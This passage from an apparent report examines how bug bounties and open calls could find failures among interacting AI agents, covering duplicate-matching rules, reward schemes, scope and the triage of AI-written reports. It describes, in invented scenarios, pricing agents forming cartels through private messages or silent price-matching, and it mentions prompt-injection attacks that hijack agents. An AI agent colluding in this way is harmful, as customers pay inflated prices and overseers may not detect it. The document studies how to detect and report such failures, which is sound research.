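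One likely reason is that the program used its discoveries to decide what to try next, while the formulas assume that each kind always has the same chance of turning up. This mismatch can also cause errors in the other direction. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research that found existing estimates for such programs significantly understated the risk of undiscovered bugs. People in a contest also adapt, especially once they can see which reports have earned money.

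Because of random variation, an estimate of the probability that the next report will be new is less reliable in a single case than on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, simulated a product with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports. The average estimate was 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. An organiser would usually prefer an estimate that is too high, since it encourages more searching, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the simulated samples.

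They also stress that the method needs a record of every encounter with a bug. If an organiser deletes duplicates, every kind of failure appears exactly once, and f1/n is always 100%, however complete the search. A bounty that pays only the first finder causes a milder form of this problem, because people may not report a bug if they suspect someone else has already found it. Organisers who want to use these estimates should keep every duplicate and might offer a small payment for each one.

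Neither formula can estimate what remains undiscovered in places where nobody has looked. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. In a contest held entirely in simulated markets with one owner per agent, f1/n might fall almost to zero even though nobody had looked for failures among agents that share a hospital's records.

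### When two reports describe the same failure

All of these estimates depend on the rule for deciding which reports match, and a small change in that rule can change the result. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), a security company had AI models look for flaws in ten small programs, with five identical runs for each model setting. Of the 158 findings that the company's own scanner had also made, 134 appeared in all five runs. The other 161 findings turned up 355 times in total, and 80 of them appeared in only one run, so the chance that the next such finding would be new was about 80/355, or 23%.

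Tal and colleagues used different matching rules for the two groups, so the results are not directly comparable. A finding matched one of the scanner's if it named the same type of flaw, but any two of the other findings matched each other only if they also gave the same file and line. If a model reported one flaw at line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next, they would have counted it as two. Some of the other findings were also false, so the 23% measures new reports more than new flaws.

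In ordinary software, two reports describe the same flaw if one patch fixes both. This test is hard to apply to reports of collusion, because a developer might retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, and either could change so much other behaviour that it would be hard to say which failure it had fixed. Böhme's method also requires that the same input always leads to the same kind of behaviour, but agents behave differently from run to run, and the same group might form a cartel one day and compete the next.

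Organisers of AI contests have sometimes grouped entries by similar wording, but this works poorly for failures between agents, because two cartels may use different words and conversations that look alike may lead to different outcomes. Matching by outcome alone is also risky. When Theodoro matched log entries by what an action had done instead of by an exact identifier, different actions with the same effect looked like one. In one of two test environments, the share of intervals that contained the true number fell from about 95% to 40%, and the error was not visible in the results.

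A better rule for multi-agent failures might compare three things:

- **Mechanism:** what the agents do to each other that produces the harm.
- **Setting:** the conditions that the mechanism needs, such as separate owners, a profit motive or a private channel. Details that make no difference to it, such as which goods the agents sell, don't count.
- **Harm:** who loses what.

If the harm, mechanism and setting all match, the second report is a duplicate. If the harm is the same but the mechanism or setting differs, it is a variant. If nobody has described the harm before, the report may show a new class of failure.

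Mechanism is the hardest of these to judge, but an experiment can replace the patch test. The judge looks for the smallest change that stops each failure, such as closing a channel. The mechanisms match only if the change that stops the first failure also stops the second, and vice versa. Because agents vary from run to run, a change counts as stopping a failure if it makes the failure much rarer over a set number of runs, by a threshold fixed in advance.

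### Trying the rule on two invented reports

In the first report, four agents sell printer paper in a simulated market. Each works for a different owner and has instructions to maximize profit. They can send one another private messages, and by the third round they have agreed on a minimum price. Buyers end up paying a fifth more.

In the second report, three agents bid for a city's parcel deliveries. They also have different owners and the same instructions, but no private channel. However, they can see all past bids. After several rounds they begin taking turns winning at a high price, and the city ends up paying a fifth more.

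In both cases, customers overpay because the sellers have stopped competing, so the harm is the same. The difference between paper and parcels doesn't matter, but the settings do differ, because the first cartel uses private messages and the second uses a public record of bids. To compare the mechanisms, the judge closes the private channel in the first case and hides past bids in the second. If each change stops its cartel, the second report is a variant and not a duplicate, because closing a private channel can't stop the parcel cartel, which never had one.

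Closing the private channel might not stop the paper sellers, because they could match one another's public prices, as Anthropic's pricing agents did. The judge would then have to close the channel and also hide the sellers' prices from one another. Hiding past bids would still be enough to stop the parcel cartel. A judge might say that both cartels have the same underlying cause, a few profit-seeking agents that can watch each other's prices, and call the second report a duplicate. Under the rule it is still a variant, because hiding prices alone would leave the paper sellers free to agree by message. Another organiser could reasonably choose a broader rule, but should do so before the reports come in.

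The rule for deciding which reports match could have a large effect on the estimates. For example, an open call might find 40 failures and a dedicated team 20. If a broad rule gives ten matches between the two lists, the capture-recapture estimate of the total number of failures is about 77. If a narrow rule gives four, the estimate is about 171. A broad rule would also merge some reports within each list, which could widen the gap further. Publishing both estimates would be sensible, as would having two judges match some of the reports separately to see how often they agree.

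Testing every pair of reports would also take many runs. Fifty reports make 1,225 pairs, and if the judge tried each report's change 20 times on the other report in the pair, that would take 49,000 runs. Sorting the reports by harm and setting first would rule out most pairs, but the sorting would also take work.

Planting known failures would avoid much of this work, because the organiser would already know the mechanism of each one and could match reports to it more easily. *Vulnerability Forecasting* mentions programmers who deliberately add flaws to see how quickly testers find them, and Takamatsu and colleagues describe experiments in which inspectors searched four documents with 15 to 29 planted defects each. An organiser could similarly build 20 known failures into a simulation and count how many the participants report. But people can only plant failures they already know about, so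 participants could find all 20 and still miss every new class of failure.

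## How rewards, scope and access decide what gets searched

The rules of an open call largely guide where participants look, even though the organiser can't direct them. Participants weigh the reward against the time a search would take. They can be paid only for failures within the programme's scope, meaning the products and faults it accepts, and they may not have enough access to the system to see a failure. Any of these factors can leave a failure unreported, however many people take part.

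### Paying the first reporter, by severity

Most bug bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, and pay more for flaws that could do more damage. Together, these rules favour quick searches for familiar flaws. Companies have good reasons for both rules, since a second report of the same flaw is worth little to them and a serious flaw could harm them badly.

Suppose a tester can spend two hours trying known tricks on a chatbot, with a 60% chance of being first to report a flaw worth $500. This pays $150 an hour on average. The same tester could spend 60 hours on a simulated market, with a 20% chance of being first to report a failure worth $7,500. This pays $25 an hour on average, and the reward would have to rise to $45,000 for the two searches to pay equally well.

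A long search also leaves more time for someone else to report the same flaw first. According to *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), companies on HackerOne took a median of 52 days to resolve a report, and anyone else who finds the flaw in that time earns nothing.

Interviews also suggest that bug hunters prefer familiar technologies. In *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, by Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), 15 of the 24 bug hunters interviewed had this preference, mostly because bugs were easier to find there. Four mentioned reproducing published bugs in other programmes, and one described how "everyone will be trying to score the same issue on different programs". Searching in these ways produces new instances of known failures, but few variants and hardly any new classes.

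Paying by severity also requires a scale, and a new class of failure has no place on it, so testers can't know in advance what finding one would earn. Seven interviewees wanted companies to pay for effort instead. That would suit slow searches better, but organisers have no reliable way to check how long somebody worked.

### A reward that rises until someone claims it

Stuart Schechter proposed letting the reward grow until somebody claims it, and Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, developed the idea using auction theory. The reward starts low, rises until someone reports a valid flaw, and then returns to its starting value. Maillart and colleagues write this as

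R(t) = R0 + εt

where R0 is the starting reward, t is the time since the last claim and ε is the rate of increase. In Ozment's example, R0 is $100 and the reward stands at $436 after 14 days without a claim. That works out at $1 an hour, although the text gives the rate as $1 a day. The company buys easy flaws cheaply, and the reward for harder ones keeps rising until somebody thinks the search is worth the time.

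The drawback of a rising reward is that someone who has found a flaw may wait for it to grow before reporting. Suppose the reward R grows by ε each day, and the finder believes there is a chance λ each day that someone else will report the flaw first. Waiting another day adds ε to the reward but brings a chance λ of losing R, so waiting is worthwhile as long as ε is larger than λR. The best time to report is when the reward reaches ε/λ.

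If the reward starts at $100 and rises by $24 a day, a finder who sees a 5% daily risk that someone else will report the failure first should wait about 16 days, until the reward reaches $480. A finder who sees a 1% risk should wait about 96 days, until it reaches $2,400. People would therefore wait longest to report the failures that few others could find, which are the ones an organiser most needs to hear about. The calculation leaves out the chance that a report of some other failure resets the reward, which would make waiting riskier.

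Testers might also agree to hold back reports until the price is high enough. To prevent this, Ozment proposes keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it includes everyone, and he warns that even an official discussion forum could help testers collude. But bug hunters learn a great deal from one another, and limiting discussion would limit that learning. Nearly all the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed described a community that often shares information.

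Choosing R0 and ε is difficult too. Maillart and colleagues point out that the right values depend on how much work a flaw takes to find, how many people are searching and how often their finds overlap, all of which are uncertain beforehand. The budget is also uncertain, because it depends on the number of failures, which the call is partly meant to discover. Ozment estimates the budget as the rate of increase times the length of the auction, plus R0 for each flaw. For a reward that starts at $1,000 and rises by $100 a day for 180 days, 20 failures would cost up to $38,000 and 60 failures up to $78,000.

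Ozment also worries about how much work testers must do before they can find anything. They have to learn the product, and with groups of agents they may also have to build a simulation. He suggests setting the first few rewards high and promising to keep the auction open until a minimum sum has been paid or a minimum time has passed. An independent third party would hold the money so that the company couldn't back out after testers had spent time on the work.

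Schechter's design would need one change for multi-agent failures. It resets the reward after every valid report, however minor the flaw, so one more instance of price-fixing would reset a reward that had been growing for months to attract reports of a new class of failure. An organiser could instead run two rewards side by side, one for failures on a published list and one for harms that are not on it. Only a new class would reset the second. The auction remains a proposal, since Ozment offered neither a formal model nor a trial. He concedes that a rising reward may not work if testers have no reason to fear that others will find the same flaw.

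### What larger rewards change

Raising rewards seems to bring in only slightly more reports. Sridhar and Ng analysed more than 50,000 valid reports to HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that a 1% higher bounty goes with 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports. The typical programme received four valid reports a month, and doubling its bounty would add about half a report a month. The true effect may be larger, because they could not account for bug severity or programme scope. They also report that an earlier study by Zhao, Grossklags and Liu found that programmes with larger rewards tended to receive more reports.

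Higher rewards affect what people look for much more than the total number of bugs they find. When Google raised its rewards in July 2024, the elasticity for all bugs was about 0.21, close to the HackerOne estimate. The highest reward for bugs in the top tier, where a flaw would have global impact, went from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues counted about six such bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. They put the elasticity for this tier at 7.2, though with so few bugs the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good also rose, from 1.5 to 5.7 a month.

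Part of the increase came from existing participants who switched to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers were already finding most of the easy bugs they could, so extra money had more effect on the difficult ones. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may account for some of the increase.

If money mainly redirects effort, it might draw some away from other programmes, but the evidence conflicts. Maillart and colleagues found that each new programme was associated with fewer reports to existing ones, while Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in a larger data set. They point out that the earlier result could partly reflect companies signing up when existing programmes were doing well.

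The Google results suggest that a large prize for multi-agent failures could draw experienced people away from other targets. They are weaker evidence that it would help people find new classes of failure. Google's top tier is defined by where a bug is, so people knew which products to search, but nobody can list harms that are still unknown.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* presents a theoretical model in which a company and a number of hackers compete to find one flaw. Each competitor's chance of finding it first is their own effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a constant for the difficulty of the search. Hackers can claim the reward or exploit the flaw, so the bounty also pays potential attackers not to attack. Under some conditions, the company should lower its reward as the number of cooperative hackers grows, and a larger crowd can even make the bounty less worthwhile. But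 because the model has only one flaw and only effort affects who finds it, it leaves out the main reason to invite a crowd to look for new failures, which is that different people find different ones.

Bug hunters do care about money, despite the low elasticity. In a survey of 159 of them by Akgul and colleagues, money ranked first among the benefits of bug hunting, learning second, and reputation near the bottom. When choosing between programmes, however, they put scope first and reward second. The difference is modest, as a hunter would rank scope above reward about 57% of the time on the survey's scale. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to find bugs. A programme that raises its rewards but leaves interacting agents out of its scope would therefore probably get few reports about them.

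### What OpenAI and Google pay for

OpenAI's safety bounty might accept some failures between agents. It launched in March 2026 and covers risks that do not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers attacks in which text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. An attack that spreads from one agent to the next could qualify, since it hijacks an agent at each step.

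Collusion without an attacker fits the rules less well. They do not mention failures between agents, so a tester would have to rely on one of two general provisions. The first covers any other potentially harmful action by an OpenAI agent if the harm is plausible and material. The second lets OpenAI consider flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If an agent joins a price cartel, the harm may be material, but it falls on the customers rather than the business using the agent. There may also be no discrete fix short of retraining the model.

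OpenAI's bug bounty for abuse and safety risks pays at most $7,500, for severe problems that testers can reproduce consistently and for which they recommend clear fixes (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). The top payout in OpenAI's main bug bounty, with bonuses, rose to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Judging by the evidence from Google, a gap this large would draw the best hunters towards conventional security flaws.

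Requiring consistent reproduction can also exclude failures that occur only some of the time. If agents form a cartel in one run out of ten, a judge who repeats the test a few times may not see one. Yet if businesses used the same agents in 1,000 similar markets, about 100 would have a cartel.

Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, excludes more. It pays up to $20,000, but prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and alignment issues are out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Collusion that agents begin without being told to would probably count as an alignment issue. Google still encourages people to report such issues, but a tester should not expect a bounty for them.

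Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives reasons for an earlier decision to exclude jailbreaks, including that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session and that jailbreaks are hard to tell apart when the reward goes to the first reporter. The first reason does not apply to collusion, which harms other people, but reports of collusion can also be very hard to tell apart.

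Google has also paid for reports of "abuse risks", which require someone to abuse the product. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define them as features that can cause unexpected damage "when leveraged in an unexpected manner". Two pricing agents that do what their owners asked would not obviously meet this definition.

### Failures that belong to no single product

These programmes base their scope on a company's own products. Google's general bounty covers web services that belong to Google or another Alphabet company, and Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude third-party websites. This works well when a flaw has a clear location, since the company that owns the faulty code can fix it.

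A failure between agents may not lie in any single product. In the traffic simulation by Hammond and colleagues, each model drove as it was trained to, and together they blocked the emergency vehicle. If the models had come from two companies, each company could have tested its own, found nothing wrong and rejected the report in good faith. No programme has to accept a report when no single product is at fault, so nobody may take responsibility for the failure.

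Bug hunters face a milder form of the problem in ordinary software. One interviewee told Akgul and colleagues about testing a permitted target that kept sending traffic to systems the programme had listed as out of scope. Companies can reduce the problem by accepting reports about components they did not write, and Microsoft has expanded its bounty to third-party code, according to a SecurityWeek headline. This helps when a third-party component is faulty, but not when a failure occurs even though every component works as intended.

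The operator of a marketplace where agents trade would be a more natural choice to take responsibility for some of these failures. It could change what the agents see, for instance by hiding past bids, without having to decide whose agent was at fault. Developers could also pay into a common fund. Ozment's auction includes an independent party that verifies reports, ranks them and pays the rewards. For multi-agent failures, that party could also decide which companies should hear about each report. In an arena like the one ARIA plans, a single organiser accepts all the reports, so nobody has to work out whose programme applies. The arena would still need a way to get developers to act on the reports.

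Testing two companies' agents together also means dealing with two sets of legal terms. Many programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Without one, people can be afraid to report what they find. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers, in which nearly a quarter had not reported a flaw because the company had no policy for receiving reports and they feared liability.

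OpenAI has extended safe harbour to research on how its models behave, even where it paid no bounty. But a company can offer safe harbour only on its own behalf. Under OpenAI's safety bounty, anyone who tests connections through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents use outside apps and data, must obey any third parties' terms of service. A tester who wants to put two companies' agents in the same market would therefore need both companies' permission. Some companies may hesitate, since *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* reports that a safe harbour can reduce the company's own payoff.

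### What a tester has to see

Schechter wanted every tester to have "full and complete" access to the product so that as many people as possible could search it at the lowest cost. For commercial software, Ozment interprets this as a working copy without the source code. A working copy of one agent is much less useful for finding collusion, which requires at least two agents and may take many rounds to develop. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded a negotiation in which the final settlement looked perfect, but one agent had disclosed a secret, which was visible only in the messages.

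A tester can build a simulation using models available to the public, or observe agents that companies are already using. These give very different kinds of access:

| What the tester needs | Own simulation | Companies' live agents |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents at once | Available if the tester can pay for them | Only agents that already deal with each other or with the tester |
| Messages between agents | All of them | Only those that the tester's own agent sends or receives |
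| Each agent's instructions and costs | Known, because the tester chose them | Usually secret |
| Repeated runs with one condition changed | Possible | Rarely possible |
| Evidence about a real market | Indirect | Direct but incomplete |

The simulation is better for discovering a mechanism, but it can use many tokens. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a tester needs 59 runs if it occurs in 5% of runs, and 299 if it occurs in 1%. If each run has four agents acting for 50 rounds, and each action uses 5,000 tokens, one run takes a million tokens. At that rate, 59 runs take 59 million, more than twice what Anthropic's coordinated agents used to find 266 software flaws. Showing what caused the failure would take further runs with, for example, the message channel closed.

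An organiser can lower these costs by supplying a simulation, free use of the models and complete logs. This might improve a call more than a larger prize would, because people who can't afford 59 runs will not enter at any plausible reward. Ozment also cites auction research in which adding a single bidder was worth more to the auctioneer than fine-tuning the price rules.

A simulation can't show what happens inside a company, and dedicated teams are more likely to get the access needed to see it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would work with OpenAI's staff to test the company's defences using its models. A similar arrangement could let outsiders read the logs of interacting agents, although this one covers OpenAI's security, not collusion. OpenAI also runs private bounties on particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers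 can apply to join. A company unwilling to publish its agents' messages might show them to a small group like these.

### How silent price-matching could escape every programme

In a hypothetical example, two online shops sell the same headphones, which each buys wholesale for $60. One shop's pricing agent uses a model from OpenAI and the other's uses a model from Google. Both agents have instructions to maximise profit, and each checks the other shop's public price every hour. Whenever one cuts its price, the other matches it within the hour, so the cut wins almost no customers. Without exchanging any messages, both agents stop cutting, and the price climbs from $65 to $85.

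The reward is the first obstacle, because a tester could earn more by trying known attacks on a chatbot. Finding this pattern would take something like the 60-hour search described earlier, which paid $25 an hour at OpenAI's $7,500 maximum. A reward that rose over time would eventually make the search worthwhile, but a finder who thought nobody else was looking would have good reason to hold the report until the reward rose further.

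Scope is a harder problem, and a larger maximum reward would not solve it. If the shops sell 10,000 pairs a month between them, customers pay an extra $200,000, which is surely material harm. OpenAI might therefore accept the report as a harmful action by one of its agents, but the rules do not require it to. The shop that uses the agent is better off, and the obvious remedy, telling the agent to ignore its rival's price, would also stop it from responding to real competition. Google would probably class the behaviour as an alignment issue and pay nothing. Each company could also argue that its own agent would have been harmless against a different rival.

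The shops have even less reason to pay for the report, because the failure raises each shop's margin from $5 to $25 a pair. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, by contrast, a company offers a bounty because it loses money when someone exploits a flaw.

Even a tester who expected no payment would have trouble proving the case. The public can see that the two prices are the same, but fierce competition would also produce equal prices, only closer to $60. To tell the difference, the tester would need to know the wholesale cost or see what happened when the agents could no longer watch each other. A simulation could test the latter. If prices rose when the agents saw each other's prices and stayed near cost when they did not, this would show that the two models can sustain high prices without communicating, but not that these two shops' agents were doing so. The records that could settle that belong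 to the shops.

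## Checking reports when AI writes many of them

Someone also has to read each report that comes in and sort it as valid, invalid or duplicate, which security teams call triage. A bounty pays only for valid reports, but reading the rest also costs the organiser money. Sending a wrong report takes the sender almost no effort, and nobody can tell that it is wrong without reading it.

Suppose that a share v of all reports are valid and a share d of the valid ones are duplicates. Out of N reports, v(1 − d)N are then new findings, so

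reports read per new finding = 1/(v(1 − d))

If 15% of reports are valid and a fifth of those are duplicates, the organiser reads about eight reports for each new finding. If the valid share falls to 5%, the number rises to 25.

The time needed to check reports depends on how convincing the wrong ones are. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and is still a lead developer. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg (2024) noted that the worst reports took only a few minutes to dismiss, while a long and well-argued wrong one could take a long time. At 25 reports per finding, about 24 are invalid. Dismissing them takes about two hours at five minutes each, but about 70 hours at three hours each.

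A valid report takes even more work. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) lists the steps: verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory, and discuss all this with the finder and the rest of the team.

### False reports

curl had run a bounty through HackerOne since 2019. It stopped paying at the end of January 2026, after the valid share had fallen below 5%, in what Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also began taking reports through GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and the flood largely dried up. But GitHub lacked features that the team wanted, such as a way to publish invalid reports and mark them as invalid. As Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026), curl therefore returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without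 paying.

More reports then arrived than ever, and they were better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15–16% described confirmed security flaws. These figures fit his other counts. *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg puts the rate at one report every 20 hours, or about 440 a year, which would produce just under 70 confirmed flaws at the confirmation rate above. He expected curl to publish close to 50 in 2026, and a month later raised this to at least 60.

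Stenberg mentions very detailed duplicate reports but doesn't say how many there were. If his 15–16% figure for valid reports excludes duplicates, the team read six or seven reports for each new flaw. If it includes them, and a third of the valid reports were duplicates, the team read about ten for each new flaw.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending payments. In an interview for etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg gave most of the credit to better AI tools and said that countless other projects had seen the same change. One was the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who handles the kernel's security reports, as saying that its security list went from two or three reports a week to about ten in 2025, and that the increase was all "slop" (worthless AI output). In 2026 the list received five to ten reports a day,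 and most were correct.

But better tools did not get rid of false reports everywhere. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under the programme that paid people to find flaws in its open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's reason, a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google had already demanded stronger proof for some reports in March. Some senders had invented ways to trigger a flaw, and others had found real mistakes in code that could never run, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026). Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks of March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Perhaps money still attracts people who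 will send anything that might earn some, but these programmes differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### More true reports than anyone can fix

HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 for a different reason, citing the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Software companies funded the programme, which had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to repairs. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, had relied on this money and had to pause its own bounty, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

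When a larger share of reports is valid, each finding takes less work, but this doesn't help a team that already has more findings than it can handle. If eight valid reports arrive each week and the team can fix five, the backlog grows by three a week, even if filters remove every false report. The team needs more people to fix flaws, or it has to accept fewer kinds of report.

curl tried several ways to reduce the load, which Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts. The team accepted no reports at all in July, and apart from one email, which Stenberg ignored, people respected the pause. Since 26 October it has asked for minor flaws to be reported in public, so that others can help to assess and fix them. It has also raised the bar for what counts as a security flaw.

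That bar strongly affects v. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software with AI, sent curl 45 supposed security flaws in one email. Curl's team confirmed five, all minor, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The valid share was 11% if only security flaws count and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. Judges of multi-agent failures would face a similar choice about whether to count agents that behave oddly but harm nobody.

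An organiser who only wants to learn how groups of agents fail doesn't have to fix each failure, so too many true reports should be less of a problem than they are for curl. False reports could be a much bigger problem than they are for curl, because a claim about agents can take far more work to check than a claim about code.

### Running the agents again

Suppose a finder reports that three agents, left to trade for four hours, sometimes divide a market between them. If this happens in a share p of runs, a judge who repeats the experiment n times will miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. This formula gives the earlier figure of 59 runs for p = 5%. Those runs take 59 × 3 × 4 = 708 agent-hours, though the wait could be as short as four hours if the organiser can do them all at once.

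A judge who does one run at a time can stop at the first failure, which for a true report would take about 19 runs on average, or 228 agent-hours. A false report takes all 59 runs. The worst reports, which took curl's maintainers a few minutes each, could therefore take three times as many agent-hours to check as the true ones. If the judge reruns every report and a fifth of the valid ones are duplicates, each new finding takes about 5,300 agent-hours when 15% of reports are valid, and about 17,100 when 5% are.

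Even then, 59 runs without a failure do not prove the finder wrong. If the agents divide the market in only 1% of runs, the judge has a 55% chance of never seeing it.

Three failures in 59 runs fit a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%, and they don't show that the agents' interaction was the cause. To test that, the judge could do another 59 runs with the agents' message channel closed, which would double the cost. Even if none of those runs failed, the judge would need more runs to be confident, because if the channel made no difference, there would still be about a one in eight chance of all three failures landing in the first set.

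Finders could save judges much of this work by recording the state of every agent shortly before the failure. If the failure follows from that state half the time, five runs from it give a 97% chance of seeing the failure at least once. These runs would confirm the last step of the failure, but they wouldn't show how often agents reach that state on their own.

### Moving the cost to the finder

An organiser can also ask finders to supply their experiment in a container, a package that holds software and everything it needs to run. In September 2026, the curl project received a report of its most serious flaw in years with a container, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. Other projects insist on a way to reproduce the bug. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires a way to trigger the problem, traces of it happening and the exact version affected. The database project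 SQLite accepts bug reports from AI agents if the reports include a reproducible test case (Willison, 2026).

For a multi-agent failure, a container could hold the simulated market, the agents' instructions and their tools, but often not the models. Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, and a developer may change or withdraw one before the judge gets to the report. A strict rule would therefore favour failures among models that anyone can download and exclude failures among agents that companies already use. It would also exclude people who can't build a container, unless the organiser supplies one and asks entrants only for their settings.

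Complete logs let a judge look for the failure before deciding whether to rerun anything. They should cover every run, including those where nothing happened, because a cartel that forms once in 200 runs is a different finding from one that forms in half of them. But a language model can easily produce a fake log, so logs can help judges choose which reports to rerun but can't replace the reruns. Logs can also take a long time to read. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* mentions a single report of 736 lines, and he now asks finders to begin with a short explanation they wrote themselves. Requiring logs would shut out a shopper who notices that two prices always move together, as well as an employee who isn't allowed to share an employer's messages.

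Nobody will want to read 708 agent-hours of logs, so organisers will probably use AI systems to judge them. HackerOne has already introduced AI tools that help its customers validate reports. But an automated judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs has a 45% chance of flagging at least one of 59, so a person would have to check whatever it flags.

An automated judge also needs criteria for what counts as a failure. A program that checks whether prices rise above a threshold would miss a harm unrelated to prices, so it could reject a new class of failure without anyone noticing. A more open-ended AI judge might accept too many invalid reports, given that curl rejected 40 of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner had labelled as security flaws. It would be safer to let automated judges sort reports of known failures and have people read any report that claims a new kind of harm.

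Entry fees make wrong reports expensive for the sender. Suppose an entrant pays a deposit F, which the organiser returns if the report is valid, along with a prize W. An entrant whose chance of success is q expects to gain qW and to lose (1 − q)F, so entering is worthwhile only if

q > F/(W + F)

With a prize of $7,500, a deposit of about $395 would deter anyone who puts their chances of winning below 5%. This includes honest people with a strange idea who doubt that the judges will count it as a failure, and they may be the ones most likely to find a new class of failure. The deposit is also a much greater obstacle for a student than for a security company.

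Reputation can do the same job without money. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) began to limit how many reports people below a certain HackerOne score can send to its public bounty programme. Newcomers get up to four reports to prove themselves. If each report has a 15% chance of being valid, a newcomer who sends four has a 52% chance that none will be. GitHub also created an invitation-only programme for people with a good record, which pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 in the public one.

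Prioritising reports by the reporter's track record probably suits GitHub, which has years of records. In a call for multi-agent failures, it would favour people who have found software flaws, and a game theorist's report would be read last. The organiser could instead let every entrant submit the same small number of reports and allow more after each valid one.

### AI systems as participants

AI already plays a part in open calls, mostly through people who use it. Stenberg wrote in autumn 2026 that curl had received hundreds of security reports within a few months, and that all of them had involved AI in some way.

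AI has clearly widened the search. The number of security flaws fixed in each release of the Linux kernel rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000, an increase that TechSpot (2026) attributes to AI. The kernel's developers find AI particularly efficient in areas that people have rarely explored. At curl, AI models try combinations of options that no user would think of, so many of the bugs they find would rarely matter in practice. In a simulated market, AI might similarly uncover failures that depend on an unusual mix of rules, and judges would have to decide whether any real market could have that mix.

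But shared tools also produce duplicate reports. The Linux kernel's documentation tells developers to treat any bug found with AI as already public, because several researchers usually find it at about the same time, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". A hundred entrants who use the same model may therefore search little more widely than a few would.

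Using several models may not solve this. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), chief executive Kara Sprague says that more models do not necessarily bring more variety, especially if they learned from similar data and examine the same targets. She thinks AI is good at finding familiar types of bug but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that people can abuse. HackerOne earns its money from the work of human researchers, so it has an interest in this argument. If she is right, people may keep an advantage in finding multi-agent failures, because many of these also depend on what a market or an organisation is supposed to do.

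Duplicates alone are a weak reason to exclude AI-written reports. Suppose good tools raised the share of valid reports from 15% to 50%. The organiser would then read fewer reports per new finding than before, unless duplicates rose from 20% to at least 76% of valid reports. This holds only if duplicates are quick to recognise, and they may not be when two reports describe similar cartels.

The organiser could also run the most common models on the simulation before the call opens, publish the findings, and pay only for ones that are not on the list. curl did something similar when it joined Anthropic's scanning service, because Stenberg thought other people would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. A year earlier, two other AI tools had flagged 809 possible problems in the project, and about 15% proved real, as Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] October 17,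 2025*. Checking a batch like this is a lot of work, but the organiser can do it before the contest's deadlines loom and reads most findings only once. Entrants could still use AI, as long as they found something with it that the organiser had not, perhaps by changing the rules of the market or having models from different developers trade with one another.

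## What open calls on AI misbehaviour have turned up

Since 2022, organisers have invited the public to look for misbehaviour in language models, image generators and AI agents. The calls differ most in who chooses which failures to look for. Some organisers list harmful acts and pay people who can get a model to carry them out. Others let entrants choose what to report, and only these calls accept reports of a new class of failure.

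### Palisade's Misalignment Bounty

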